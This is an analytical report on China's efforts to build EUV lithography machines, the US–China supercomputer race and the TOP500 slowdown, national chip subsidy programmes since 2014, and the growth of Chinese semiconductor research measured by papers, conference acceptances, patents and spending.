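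In October 2026 a Chinese start-up demonstrated another EUV light source, with 90 percent Chinese components. Its output was 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML needed 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour. If speed rose in proportion to power, 15 watts would be enough for seven or eight wafers an hour.

| Chinese machine | What its makers or news reports describe | Use in commercial chipmaking by late 2026 |
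|---|---|---|
| SMEE packaging machines | On sale for years | Yes, but not for printing transistors |
| SMEE 90 nm DUV machine | Prototype in 2011 | Almost none |
| Immersion DUV machines | Tests at SMIC; about five due in 2026 | No evidence of volume production |
| Shenzhen EUV prototype | Produces EUV light | None; no working chips reported |
| Start-up's EUV light source | 15 watts at a demonstration | None |

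Chinese state media don't claim more than this. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), a September article in the state-run Global Times, reviewed China's recent successes in memory chips, processors and etching tools but did not mention a lithography machine. An economist in the article said that advanced manufacturing still lagged behind the world's leaders.

AI Futures Project used ASML's history to estimate when China might catch up. ASML and its partners took 23 years to get from the founding of EUV LLC in 1997 to 5 nm production in 2020. Adding 23 years gives 2038 if China's effort began in 2015, when EUV became an official goal, or 2044 if it began in earnest in 2021. A second method starts from the Shenzhen prototype, which resembles the machines ASML had between 2006 and 2008. Those were 12 to 14 years from 5 nm production, so China would reach it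 between 2037 and 2039. The same two methods give 2032 to 2038 for Chinese immersion machines that can make 7 nm chips on a commercial scale.

These estimates came out before the news about Aishengna, but they assumed that China might start mass-producing a less capable immersion machine in 2027. Production in 2026 is only slightly ahead of that schedule.

One company's history is weak evidence for a forecast, and China could well be faster than ASML. Its engineers know that EUV works and can skip approaches that failed, such as the xenon ASML tried before tin. ASML's 23 years also include a period when better DUV machines made EUV less urgent, whereas China has no alternative supplier. AI may speed up the software and simulation, though not the months of testing on real wafers. But ASML could rely on Zeiss and Trumpf, which were already among the best in the world. Chinese suppliers have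 much less experience, and domestic producers have less than 1 percent of the market even for the light-sensitive chemicals that DUV machines need. Commercial EUV production in China by 2030 would be remarkably fast, but the early or middle 2030s seem possible.

### What China's work adds to the frontier

Most of this research repeats what ASML has already done. In Shenzhen, about 100 recent graduates take lithography parts apart and put them back together while cameras record each desk. That may be a sensible way to learn, but it doesn't advance the technology. If China has a commercial EUV machine in the 2030s, it will probably resemble those ASML sold around 2020. ASML has since developed machines with wider-angle optics that print smaller features.

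A second supplier could still make computing cheaper. Chinese chipmakers would be able to make more advanced chips, and ASML might have to lower its prices if Chinese machines became good enough to export. But competition could also slow ASML's research, because losing Chinese customers would leave it less money to develop new machines. China provided about 16 percent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, nearly all from older technology.

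The bigger loss to the frontier may be the sales that ASML can't make to China. AI Futures Project thinks that Chinese companies could eventually want more than 100 EUV machines a year, well over twice what ASML produced in 2022. Those orders would help pay for ASML's next generation of machines in an open market, but under export controls China spends the money on recreating the previous generation.

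Some of the Chinese work may be new. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator instead of tin droplets, and have reportedly received funding for a test site. An accelerator could be much more powerful than ASML's source, which is getting harder to improve. The American start-up xLight is working on a different accelerator design. insideHPC's *Taking on ASML* (2025) reported that the US government agreed in outline in December 2025 to invest $150 million in the company. Another American company, Substrate, has gone back to X-rays and hopes to replace ASML's machines altogether.

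AI Futures Project attributes the growing number of such projects partly to ASML's monopoly, which gives others a reason to look for alternatives. That is some evidence for Bostrom's view, since the lack of competition has attracted competitors. But some are much closer to market than others. xLight plans to connect its light source to ASML's existing machines and hopes to print wafers by 2028. Substrate has to develop a complete machine, and ASML took 13 years to get from its first prototypes to a commercial product.

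## State-funded races in supercomputers and chips

Chipmakers paid for most of the later research on EUV, but governments have also competed directly, first to own the fastest supercomputer and, since 2014, to build up their chip industries. Rivalry raised public spending on both. However, supercomputers as a group improved much more slowly after 2013, while the race was at its height, and most of the chip money has gone into factories instead of research.

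### From Tianhe-1A to LineShine

A small group of researchers has published the TOP500, a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, twice a year since 1993. Owners submit their own results on the Linpack test, which measures how quickly a machine solves a huge set of linear equations using precise 64-bit numbers. One petaflop is a million billion calculations a second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops.

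China first led the Top500 list of supercomputers in November 2010 with Tianhe-1A, which got its speed from Intel and Nvidia chips. Its successor, Tianhe-2, took first place in June 2013, two years earlier than expected, according to insideHPC's *It's Official* (2013). Tianhe-2 was almost twice as fast as the fastest American machine, but it ran on 80,000 Intel chips. Jack Dongarra, one of the list's editors, visited its developers that May and told IT-Online that the operating system, the software and the network linking the processors were mainly Chinese.

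In February 2015 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of American technology to Tianhe-2's builder, the National University of Defense Technology, and to three Chinese supercomputing centres. The department said they were using their machines for work on nuclear explosives. Intel could no longer supply the chips for a planned upgrade of Tianhe-2, so Chinese engineers designed their own accelerators. The upgraded machine reached 61 petaflops in 2018, about two years later than planned.

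China took a new lead well before that, in June 2016, when it unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which reached 93 petaflops using only Chinese-designed processors. The American ban probably strengthened a policy that China was already following. Many people concluded that the ban had backfired, but TaihuLight appeared only 16 months after it, and a processor takes years to design. An earlier Sunway machine had also run on Chinese processors in 2011.

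TaihuLight did about three times as much computation per watt as Tianhe-2, but its weakness was memory. On HPCG, a test that depends heavily on how fast a machine can fetch data, it reached only 0.3 percent of its theoretical peak, while Japan's Fugaku later reached 2.8 percent of its own, according to a table in Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026).

The United States responded with a programme to build an exascale computer, one that reaches an exaflop. President Obama ordered the programme in July 2015, and the Department of Energy spent about $1.8 billion on software and on research contracts with chip companies between 2016 and 2024. The machines cost another $500 million to $600 million each. In late 2016, six months after TaihuLight appeared, the department moved the target date for its first exascale machine from 2023 to 2021. Frontier, built with AMD chips, passed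 an exaflop in May 2022, a little after the revised target but ahead of the original one.

| Machine | First led the list | Country | Speed when first ranked top (petaflops) | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-1A | November 2010 | China | 2.57 | Intel and Nvidia |
| Tianhe-2 | June 2013 | China | 33.9 | Intel |
| TaihuLight | June 2016 | China | 93 | Chinese |
| Summit | June 2018 | United States | 122 | IBM and Nvidia |
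| Fugaku | June 2020 | Japan | 415 | Fujitsu |
| Frontier | June 2022 | United States | 1,102 | AMD |
| El Capitan | November 2024 | United States | 1,742 | AMD |
| LineShine | June 2026 | China | 2,198 | Chinese |

(The table leaves out three Japanese and American machines that led between Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2.)

China had stopped submitting its best machines by the time Frontier took the lead. According to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, it stopped around 2021, after the United States had restricted sales to more Chinese supercomputer builders. The Standard's *China beats US with worlds fastest supercomputer* gives the date as 2023. Dongarra has said that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit results, and that the aim was to avoid American attention. At least two machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, appeared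 in scientific papers but never on the list.

China returned in June 2026 with LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that is 22 percent faster than El Capitan. Dongarra reports that work on its hardware began in 2023, but nobody has said publicly who made its processors or with what process. Tom's Hardware considers SMIC's 7 nm-class process the obvious candidate, because TSMC and EUV machines are unavailable. Reports suggest that LineShine's builders used no public money. If so, it is unusual for a race between governments, although a national supercomputing centre houses it.

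LineShine became the fastest machine mainly by being very large. It uses 42 percent more electricity than El Capitan and does about 15 percent less computation per watt. That efficiency is impressive if its chips really come from an older manufacturing process, but it doesn't advance the state of the art. Its design is more original. Instead of separate accelerators, LineShine uses general-purpose processors with built-in circuits for the matrix arithmetic that AI and many simulations need. Dongarra sees this design as a new direction for supercomputers. LineShine also leads the HPCG ranking, so its advantage isn't limited to a single test.

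### Why supercomputers improved more slowly

In June 1993 the 500 machines on the TOP500 list had a combined speed of 1.17 teraflops, or about a thousandth of a petaflop, according to slides from TOP500 (2018). By June 2013 the total had reached 223 petaflops, which works out to growth of 84 percent a year. In November 2026 it was 19,570 petaflops, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). That is growth of 40 percent a year since 2013.

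On a graph where each step up means ten times the speed, the total climbs in almost a straight line until 2013, then rises at a little over half that slope. If the earlier trend had continued, the combined speed would now be nearly 800 exaflops, forty times what it is.

Growth in the combined performance of the TOP500 supercomputers slowed sharply just after Tianhe-2 took the lead. The total more than doubled in the year to November 2012, from 74 to 162 petaflops, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2012). It grew by 54 percent in the next year and by only 24 percent in the year after that, when TOP500's *Highlights* (2014) noted the slowdown.

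Growth has varied since then. The total rose by 31 percent in the year to November 2026, but would have risen by only about 16 percent without LineShine. Only 27 machines on the November list were new, which TOP500 (2026) called the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". Until about 2012, lists had averaged 190 new machines.

The best analysis of the slowdown comes from the list's own editors. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, looked first at the slowest machine on the list, whose speed grew by 91 percent a year until 2008 and by 55 percent afterwards. They then took the new machines on each list that used ordinary processors and split their growth into two parts:

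growth in a machine's speed = growth in the number of processors × growth in the speed of each processor

The number of processors in a typical new machine grew by 29 percent a year until 2008, and by only 7 percent a year after that. The speed of each processor grew by 45 percent a year throughout. Combined, these rates give growth in total speed of 87 percent a year for the early period and 55 percent for the later one, which is close to what happened. The slowdown before 2015 therefore came mainly from buyers increasing the size of their machines more slowly, rather than from slower progress in processors.

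In 2019 Strohmaier offered an explanation based on the end of Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors could run faster without using more power. According to The Next Platform, he thought companies were disappointed by new machines and put off buying them, which slowed growth at the bottom of the list from 2008. Government laboratories had steady budgets, so they could save for an extra year or two and buy a larger machine. Their machines dominate the combined total, so it kept growing at the old rate until 2013.

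Strohmaier and colleagues found that processors did not improve more slowly after 2008, which makes this account less convincing. But heat could still have mattered through the electricity bill. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, points out that a centre at the limit of its power supply has to put up a new building or wait for more efficient chips. Tianhe-2 needed 17.8 megawatts, and LineShine needs 42. Owners have also kept their machines for longer. The average machine on the list was less than eight months old before 2008 and more than fifteen months old by 2013.

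Government rivalry may have delayed the slowdown in the fastest supercomputers. Between November 2010 and June 2016, when China and the United States were competing most openly, the speed of the fastest machine grew by 90 percent a year. That was no faster than in the 1990s, but much faster than the 55 percent a year for machines at the bottom of the list, where commercial buyers are more common. Since June 2016 the speed of the fastest machine has grown by about 35 percent a year. Much of the earlier growth came from paying for bigger machines, so that growth is better evidence that rivalry raised spending than that rivalry improved the technology.

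The race may have led other buyers to delay purchases. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* suggests that a famous target such as exascale attracts investment but also encourages customers to wait until others have tested the new technology.

The American programme probably helped improve chips, though nobody can say by how much. Its research contracts supported AMD's work on joining several small chips in one package, and AMD sells a close relative of El Capitan's chip as an AI accelerator. Public money meant for a race with China therefore also helped give Nvidia an American competitor. In a newer $1 billion deal, AMD is developing two more machines with the Department of Energy. The first, Lux, ranked 14th in November 2026 (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*).

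### What the list leaves out

China had 109 machines on the TOP500 list in November 2015, up from 37 a few months earlier, according to eWeek's *Supercomputing Trends*. By November 2026 it had 18, against 163 for the United States, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The fall reflects secrecy far more than any decline in Chinese computing, so the count does not show which country is ahead.

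The missing Chinese machines don't explain the slowdown, however. If they had a combined speed of 5 exaflops, more than twice LineShine's, adding them to the total would raise growth since 2013 from 40 to 42 percent a year. Matching the old trend would take more than 750 missing exaflops.

Private AI clusters are a much bigger omission. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run enormous systems, but most cloud companies don't submit theirs (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told reporters that if they did, LineShine "would not crack the top five". *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading AI machines was doubling every nine months and that companies owned most of them. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the record low number of new machines to AI data centres, which are taking up the new hardware.

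Linpack also suits some machines better than others. SoftBank Corp., a Japanese telecommunications company, owns CHIE-4, which uses Nvidia's B200 accelerators. CHIE-4 reaches only 6 percent of LineShine's speed on Linpack. But on a related test that allows less precise numbers, as most AI work does, it reaches 42 percent, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). LineShine ranks only fourth on that test, with less than half of El Capitan's speed.

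The bend in the graph therefore reflects a real slowdown in traditional supercomputers, which mostly serve scientists and engineers, but not in computing as a whole. Since about 2020, the fastest growth has come from companies that expect to sell AI services. Governments bought a few very large machines for national prestige, but that spending never grew the way the AI companies' spending has.

### Chip programmes since 2014

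In 2014 China set up a national fund with about 139 billion yuan to invest in chip companies. It added a second fund with 204 billion yuan in 2019 and a third with 344 billion in 2024. The three funds total almost $100 billion at the exchange rates of the time. The finance ministry, state banks and other state bodies provide most of the money, and the funds buy shares instead of giving grants. About two thirds of the first fund's investments went to manufacturing, and only about 6 percent went to toolmakers and materials suppliers, where China was weakest. The third fund puts more emphasis on these two groups.

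Local governments also spent heavily, sometimes with poor results. In Wuhan, a company called Hongxin promised a $20 billion factory for chips as advanced as 7 nm, but collapsed in 2021 without selling a chip. In 2022 the authorities investigated several managers of the national fund for corruption.

China's latest plan for its electronics industry, published in September 2026, puts chips first among its 17 tasks. According to People's Daily's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026), the plan covers every stage from design software and materials to manufacturing tools and packaging. One Chinese analyst described the goal as an industry that "cannot be easily crippled" and can lead in selected areas. Most of this is catch-up research, meant to replace things that China can't reliably buy. Some of it could be new, such as work on chips made from gallium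 oxide or diamond and on memory that also does calculations.

Under the plan, electronics companies should have revenue of 30 trillion yuan a year by 2030, about 50 percent more than now, and spend 3.5 percent of it on research. That research spending would come to about 1 trillion yuan, or nearly $160 billion, but it covers everything from phones to batteries, and companies would pay most of it. If the share of revenue spent on research stayed constant, research budgets would grow by about 8 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining Moore's law required research effort to grow by about 7 percent a year after allowing for rising wages. Chinese wages are rising too, so the plan would increase research effort faster than that only if companies also spent a larger share of their revenue on research.

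The United States responded in August 2022 with the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $52.7 billion. Congress passed it partly out of fear of China and partly because of the chip shortage during the pandemic. About $39 billion was for building factories, $11 billion for research run by the Commerce Department and $2 billion for defence research. Companies could also claim a tax credit worth 25 percent of their investment in factories and equipment. In July 2025, Congress raised the credit to 35 percent for projects that begin construction by the end of 2026.

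Support for factories grew, but the research programme shrank. In August 2025 the Commerce Department took back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, the non-profit it had chosen to run a new national chip research centre. It also cancelled a $285 million institute that was going to develop computer simulations of chip factories. Some of the research money has since gone into shares of individual companies, including the planned investment in xLight, the EUV light-source start-up. The Act also authorised large increases in basic science budgets, but Congress never provided most of the money.

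The US government also changed its terms for manufacturers in August 2025, when it converted $8.9 billion in grants for Intel into a stake of about 10 percent. The stake gave the government a share of any future profits but did not require Intel to do any extra research.

The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 aimed to raise €43 billion in public and private investment and to bring Europe's share of world chip production to 20 percent by 2030. In 2025, EU auditors predicted that the share would reach only 11.7 percent by then. Intel had already postponed a German factory that was due to receive almost €10 billion in aid, and it cancelled the project that July. The Act's research part has gone better. It includes a €2.5 billion test line at Imec, partly funded by ASML and other companies, where companies can try out processes beyond 2 nm.

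Japan has spent money to attract foreign chipmakers and to return to the leading edge itself. It promised about 1.2 trillion yen for two TSMC factories, and by 2025 it had committed about 1.7 trillion yen to Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make 2 nm chips. Rapidus uses technology it developed with IBM. If it succeeds, it will be the fourth manufacturer at the leading edge, but TSMC began producing the same generation of chips in 2025.

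South Korea announced a 26 trillion won package in 2024 and later enlarged it to 33 trillion. Most of the original package was cheap loans and infrastructure for Samsung, SK Hynix and their suppliers. The government also cut its research budget for all fields by about 15 percent in 2024, but reversed that decision a year later.

India, which Muehlhauser and Salamon named along with China as a source of new research, started its chip subsidy programme in December 2021 with 760 billion rupees, about $10 billion. The national government pays up to half the cost of a factory, and states often add more. The most advanced factory it had approved by 2025 will make 28 nm chips, which TSMC first mass-produced in 2011. India already has many chip designers, mostly working for foreign companies, but the subsidies mainly support factories and packaging plants. The subsidies could make older chips cheaper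 and help train engineers, but any effect on the most advanced chips would come much later.

| Programme | Mainly for factories | Mainly for research |
|---|---|---|
| China's three national funds, 2014–2024 | About $100 billion in share purchases | No separate sum |
| US CHIPS and Science Act, 2022 | $39 billion, plus tax credits | $13 billion, since reduced |
| EU Chips Act, 2023 | Most of €43 billion, including private money | €3.3 billion from the EU budget |
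| Japan, 2021–2025 | About $8 billion for TSMC | About $12 billion for Rapidus |
| South Korea, 2024 | About $15 billion, mostly loans | About $4 billion, including training |
| India, 2021 | About $10 billion | At most 2.5 percent of the total |

These sums are not strictly comparable, because a loan costs a government much less than a grant of the same size, and a share purchase may make a profit. The funding for Rapidus is also hard to classify, because Japan's government counts it as research but much of it pays for a production line.

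Even so, the research column totals only about $32 billion over five years or more. That is roughly $6 billion a year, about a tenth of what American chip firms alone spend on research. If companies did not cut their own research budgets in response, the public money would raise research effort by less than the growth Moore's law used to need over two years. But companies may well cut back, as happened with SEMATECH. The factory subsidies could add something, because process engineers learn a lot from running a production line, but that learning mostly makes existing chips cheaper.

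### Who learns from a subsidised factory?

Governments usually subsidise factories to benefit their own companies, but some of what those companies learn reaches competitors abroad. One country's spending can therefore lower costs for everyone. If the knowledge stayed at home, each country's subsidy in a subsidy race would mostly take business from the others.

In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) used software to search a large collection of policy documents and classify the support governments had given to chipmakers. They also built an economic model of the companies that make chips for others, to estimate how much costs fall as a factory gains experience and how much of that experience helps factories elsewhere.

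Goldberg and colleagues found that every major chip industry had received substantial government help, and that China's subsidies were not unusually large for the size of its market. Companies learned from experience, but less than people commonly believe, and a significant part of the benefit reached other countries. The researchers think customers carry much of this knowledge, because a chip designer such as Nvidia or AMD works closely with its manufacturers and can take what it learns from one to another. They describe their estimates as preliminary and had not yet used their model to simulate a subsidy race.

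Irwin and Klenow's results for DRAM show how large such an effect could be. In their formula, 100 extra chips from one company gave each foreign competitor about as much experience as making 32 chips itself. Four foreign competitors would together gain the equivalent of about 128 chips, more than the subsidised company gained. Goldberg and colleagues' smaller estimate of learning suggests smaller cost savings in contract manufacturing, but they could still be widely shared.

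This supports the hopeful view of subsidy races only while companies are free to trade and work together. Goldberg and colleagues stress that knowledge crosses borders because companies choose to share it through licences, joint research and foreign factories. Companies can also withhold it, and governments can order them to. Export controls are designed to stop the most valuable of these exchanges with China, so Chinese subsidies today probably help foreign chipmakers less, and benefit less from their knowledge, than subsidies did in the 1990s.

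### Duplication or insurance

Critics of national chip programmes complain that governments are paying several times for the same thing. Hongxin's empty factory in Wuhan is an extreme case. More often, a programme reproduces technology that already works elsewhere, which doesn't make the best chips any better. China's engineers are rebuilding ASML's machines, Rapidus is following TSMC to 2 nm, and India is building factories for a fifteen-year-old process.

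Defenders reply that nobody knows in advance which project will succeed. Suppose each attempt to develop a new technology has an independent 30 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds rises to 51 percent with two attempts and 66 percent with three. Each additional attempt adds less than the last, but it may still be worth paying for if the technology is valuable enough.

The calculation depends on the attempts being independent. Three projects that use the same method are likely to fail for the same reason. The X-ray, electron-beam and EUV projects of the 1990s protected against this because they used different methods, but TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Rapidus all use stacked nanosheets at 2 nm. A fourth company would protect customers if an earthquake or a war stopped production in Taiwan, which is a good reason for a subsidy, but it would offer little protection if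 nanosheets reached their limits.

Supercomputers are a better example of useful variety. American export controls kept Chinese engineers from buying enough GPUs, and Tom's Hardware gives this as the main reason they built machines without them. LineShine's designers therefore tried an approach that American laboratories had largely given up, and their machine beat the American ones on two of the three main tests. If AI and scientific computing continue to merge, that design may be useful outside China too. But the same restrictions have forced China to put far more effort into recreating manufacturing tools, where there is less to discover.

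A country can get this kind of insurance without a foreign rival by ordering machines from competing domestic suppliers. The Department of Energy expected Intel's Aurora to be its first exascale machine, but it also ordered Frontier from AMD and the supercomputer maker Cray. Frontier passed an exaflop in 2022, while Aurora was years late and did not do so until 2024. The same American laboratories could use both.

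## China's growth in chip research

Public money for factories does little to advance chip technology unless researchers are finding ways to make better chips. By most counts, China now publishes more chip research than any other country. Its researchers wrote 44 percent of the world's semiconductor papers in 2024, and its teams have 44 percent of the places at the main chip design conference of 2027. But companies do most of the work that ends up in products, and China's listed chip companies account for only about 12 percent of the chip industry's research spending worldwide.

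### Papers and citations

*The state of global chip research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), covers about 475,000 articles on chip design and manufacturing from 2018 to 2023. Chinese institutions contributed to 34 percent of them and American institutions to 15 percent. Asia Times gives the totals as 160,852 and 71,688, with an average of 14.8 citations per Chinese article and 17.6 per American one.

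The averages are misleadingly favorable to American research because American articles are older on average and have had more time to collect citations. They are older because China's annual output grew by 41 percent over the period while American output shrank by 17 percent, according to a table from VIF, an Indian think tank. ETO also ranked articles only against others from the same year, which removes this problem. Chinese authors contributed to 50 percent of the most-cited tenth, and American authors to 22 percent. China published more than twice as many articles as the United States, so the rates were similar, with about 15 percent of each country's articles reaching the top tenth.

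Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, though. If researchers tend to cite colleagues in their own country, a country with many researchers will get more citations for the same work. Chinese universities also spent years paying cash bonuses for papers, until the government moved to stop this in 2020. Some researchers buy authorship from "paper mills", businesses that produce fraudulent or low-quality articles. In December 2024 China's highest court told lower courts to crack down on these businesses.

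The US National Science Board's *Semiconductor Research Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2025) goes back further. It reports that Chinese output rose from 2,099 articles in 2002 to 38,209 in 2023, or about 15 percent a year. China overtook the United States in 2011. American output peaked at 8,460 articles in 2018 and fell to 5,857 in 2023, fewer than in 2002. India's output grew almost as fast as China's, from 556 articles to 9,813, and passed that of the United States in 2020. China and India together account for 71 percent of the world's increase, so Muehlhauser and Salamon's expectation about the two countries has held for chip research as well as for science in general.

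*International Collaboration in Semiconductor Research* (2026), from the National Science Foundation's statistics agency, NCSES, extends the series to 2024, when the world total passed 100,000 articles. The foundation counts any article that a database links to semiconductors, which probably includes work on solar cells and LEDs. It also splits credit for each joint article among the authors' countries, which lowers the American figure because Americans write so many papers with researchers abroad.

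Neither count includes research that companies keep secret. A chipmaker that finds a way to get more working chips from each wafer has good reason not to publish it, whereas a university gains from publishing its discoveries. The Chinese Academy of Sciences published 14,387 chip articles between 2018 and 2023, more than seven times as many as Samsung, which published the most of any chipmaker. CETC, the leading Chinese chipmaker, came fifth among chipmakers with 594, behind Samsung, STMicroelectronics, Intel and TSMC. ETO also undercounts Chinese research because it leaves out articles without an English abstract, but the secret industrial work is probably the more important omission for forecasting better chips.

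### Circuits at the main design conference

The International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), which meets in San Francisco every February, sets a higher standard than most journals. 李 (2026) explains in *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战* that authors have to present measurements from a real chip, not just simulations. China's share of ISSCC papers has tripled in five years.

| Conference | Papers from China, including Hong Kong and Macau | All papers | China's share | American share |
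|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 29 | about 200 | 14.5% | 35% |
| 2023 | 59 | 198 | 30% | 20% |
| 2026 | 96 | 257 | 37% | about 20% |
| 2027 | 124 | 279 | 44% | 18% |

The first two rows come from DEEC's *China overcomes US and wins research crown at global conference* (2022), a Portuguese engineering department's version of a Nikkei story. For 2026, the Chinese count comes from Chuang and Hsiao's *China submits 96 papers to top chip design conference*, and the total comes from Tang's *Four Papers from the School of Information Science and Engineering, Southeast University* (2025). The 2027 figures come from *2027國際固態電路研討會 台灣10篇論文入選* (2026), by Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社).

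China leads mainly because its teams submit so many papers. They submitted 460 for 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *ISSCC 2027台灣10篇論文入選 NVIDIA高速LPU將引領風騷* (2026), and ISSCC accepted 124, or 27 percent, the same rate as for all submissions. The Chinese rate is slightly lower if the 460 excludes Hong Kong and Macau. Reviewers therefore judged Chinese work to be about average for a very selective field. China's growth has not reduced the number of American papers, which rose from 40 in 2023 to 49 in 2027.

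These numbers are still a poor measure of how much research a country does. In 2023 the University of Macau had 15 papers, from a group of about three dozen academics and doctoral students. TSMC had two, though it spends about $6 billion a year on research. Three universities (Macau, Tsinghua and Peking) produced 34 of the 59 Chinese papers.

A circuit presented at a conference may also be hard to manufacture. Researchers need only a few good chips to measure, while a factory needs most of the chips on every wafer to work. Samsung had the most impressive new design for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds AI accelerators, at the 2026 conference. But only around half of the chips made with the underlying memory process had worked the year before, according to *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026). Samsung is one of the world's most experienced memory makers, and a newer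 company would probably find it harder to move a design into production.

### Patents, money and people

Patents should capture some of the industrial research that articles miss. China held 5.01 million valid invention patents in mid-2025, 13 percent more than a year earlier, and companies owned about three quarters of them, according to Global Times' *Listed firms' R&D focus shows how innovation boosts Chinese brands' global edge* (2025). That total covers every field, so it is a weak measure of chip research. Local governments in China also subsidised patents for years, which encouraged companies to file for minor inventions. Chip companies everywhere keep many manufacturing methods secret instead of patenting them, because a patent must explain how the invention works.

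Research spending is closer to what Bloom and colleagues measured. In 2025, 238 chip companies listed on China's domestic stock exchanges spent a record 107.1 billion yuan (about $15 billion) on research, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. Nvidia alone spent $18.5 billion in its latest financial year. The Chinese spending is also divided among many companies, only 30 of which spent more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million). Designing a single chip for a leading-edge process can cost more than that.

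TrendForce reports that listed Chinese chip companies spent 10.45 percent of their revenue on research in the first three quarters of 2025. ITIF puts the figure for American chip companies at 17.7 percent. The difference partly reflects the kinds of companies, because Nvidia and other design firms have no factories to pay for. It could also mean that Chinese research spending has room to grow even if sales don't.

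The listed chip companies' total excludes universities, state laboratories and Huawei, which may do more chip research than any other Chinese company. CGTN (2026) reports that China spent 3.93 trillion yuan on research in all fields in 2025, 8.1 percent more than in 2024. The listed chip companies' total is less than 3 percent of that amount.

New companies are another sign of growth. Founders started 1,342 chip companies worldwide between 2015 and 2025, including 640 in China and 248 in the United States, according to Korean research reported in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Tops Chip Startup Investments With USD 30 B* (2025). China also attracted 53 percent of the money invested in chip start-ups. With so many small companies entering the same markets, several are probably designing similar products, so new knowledge has likely grown less than the number of companies.

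China is also training far more researchers than before. In 2021, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology projected that Chinese universities would award about 77,000 doctorates a year in science, engineering and related subjects by 2025, compared with about 40,000 in the United States. Only some of these graduates will work on chips. Writing conference papers is part of their training. Tang lists four papers from Southeast University in Nanjing, and doctoral students are the first authors of three and a postdoctoral researcher is the first author of the fourth. Many Chinese students who might once have had to go abroad for this training can now get it at home.

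But a new graduate can't replace an engineer who has spent twenty years making a production line work. China has tried to hire such people from foreign companies, including the former ASML engineers who worked on the EUV prototype in Shenzhen. A few returning specialists can matter more than thousands of graduates if they know why earlier attempts failed. They mostly speed up catch-up research, though, because they bring knowledge that a foreign company already has.

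### Where China leads and where it trails

Chinese research is strongest in fields that don't need the most advanced factories, where good ideas matter more than access to EUV machines. All four of the Southeast University papers are about radio circuits. One team built its transmitter with 0.13-micron features, a size that was new in 2001. The Macau group specialises in analogue circuits, which handle continuous signals such as sound or radio waves and often gain little from smaller transistors.

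Experts also rate China highly in some digital technologies. KISTEP, a South Korean government research institute, asked 39 specialists to score countries against the world's best, set at 100. China scored 88.3 for energy-efficient AI chips, compared with 84.1 for South Korea, and 94.1 for high-density and resistance-based memory, compared with 90.9. These are the opinions of a small group, and South Korean experts who want more government support have some reason to emphasise that their country has fallen behind. The memory scores are especially hard to reconcile with sales, because South Korean companies still dominate the market for the most advanced memory.

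China trails most in manufacturing. Chen Yunji, who co-founded the Chinese AI chip company Cambricon, told Nature that the country's ability to make high-end chips lags behind its ability to design them, partly because of American export controls. The gap is clearest in lithography, but chipmakers also need reliable tools for measuring, depositing and etching layers a few atoms thick. Research in these areas requires running thousands of wafers through a working production line, which university groups can't do. Zachary Arnold, an analyst at ETO, told Nature that the paper counts don't show China leading in chipmaking now but do show "where things are headed".

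### New routes

Optimists about Chinese chip research say that export controls and the slowdown in transistor scaling have pushed it towards technologies nobody has mastered yet. The South China Morning Post argues that research at Chinese universities could influence the next generation of chips and put China ahead.

New materials are the most distant of these possibilities. Several of the world's ten most-cited chip articles from 2018 to 2023 are about two-dimensional materials, such as graphene, which are sheets one or a few atoms thick. Imec's roadmap places transistors with channels made of these materials after the CFETs of the 2030s. In 2025 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai built a working 32-bit processor from one of them, molybdenum disulphide. The result was new but a long way from a product. The processor had 5,900 transistors, far more than earlier attempts, but a modern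 AI accelerator has over 100 billion.

Some groups are trying to make computing more efficient with ordinary silicon. Computing in memory does multiplications inside the memory, which avoids much of the data movement. An online index of conference papers, *ISSCC 2026*, lists a Chinese team's design, made with an old 28 nm process, that reaches about 117 trillion operations per second per watt on 8-bit numbers. That figure covers a single block of circuitry, and a complete chip would need power for many other things, such as fetching data from outside. Still, if the method works in large chips, it could partly make up for an older manufacturing process.

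Photonics uses light instead of electricity to move data or do arithmetic. In 2024 researchers at Tsinghua University presented Taichi, a chip that does some of an AI model's calculations with light. Light can carry a lot of data while producing little heat, but the results usually have to be converted back to electrical signals before a computer can store them, which uses energy. Nvidia and TSMC are also investing heavily in photonics, mainly for connections between chips, so China has strong competition.

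Stacking is the approach closest to the market. Huawei has four papers at the 2027 conference, according to IT之家's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示五层混合键合HBM、逻辑芯片3D堆叠等先进技术* (2026). One describes a processor for expensive phones that divides the circuits within each functional block between bonded layers of silicon, a design Huawei calls LogicFolding. Signals can then take short vertical connections instead of long wires across the chip. Another describes a power supply stacked with an AI processor, which Huawei says saves 59 watts. A third describes custom memory made from five bonded wafers, with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as in the Samsung memory that Ahmad and colleagues describe. Huawei has not yet said how fast its memory is or how many of the stacks work.

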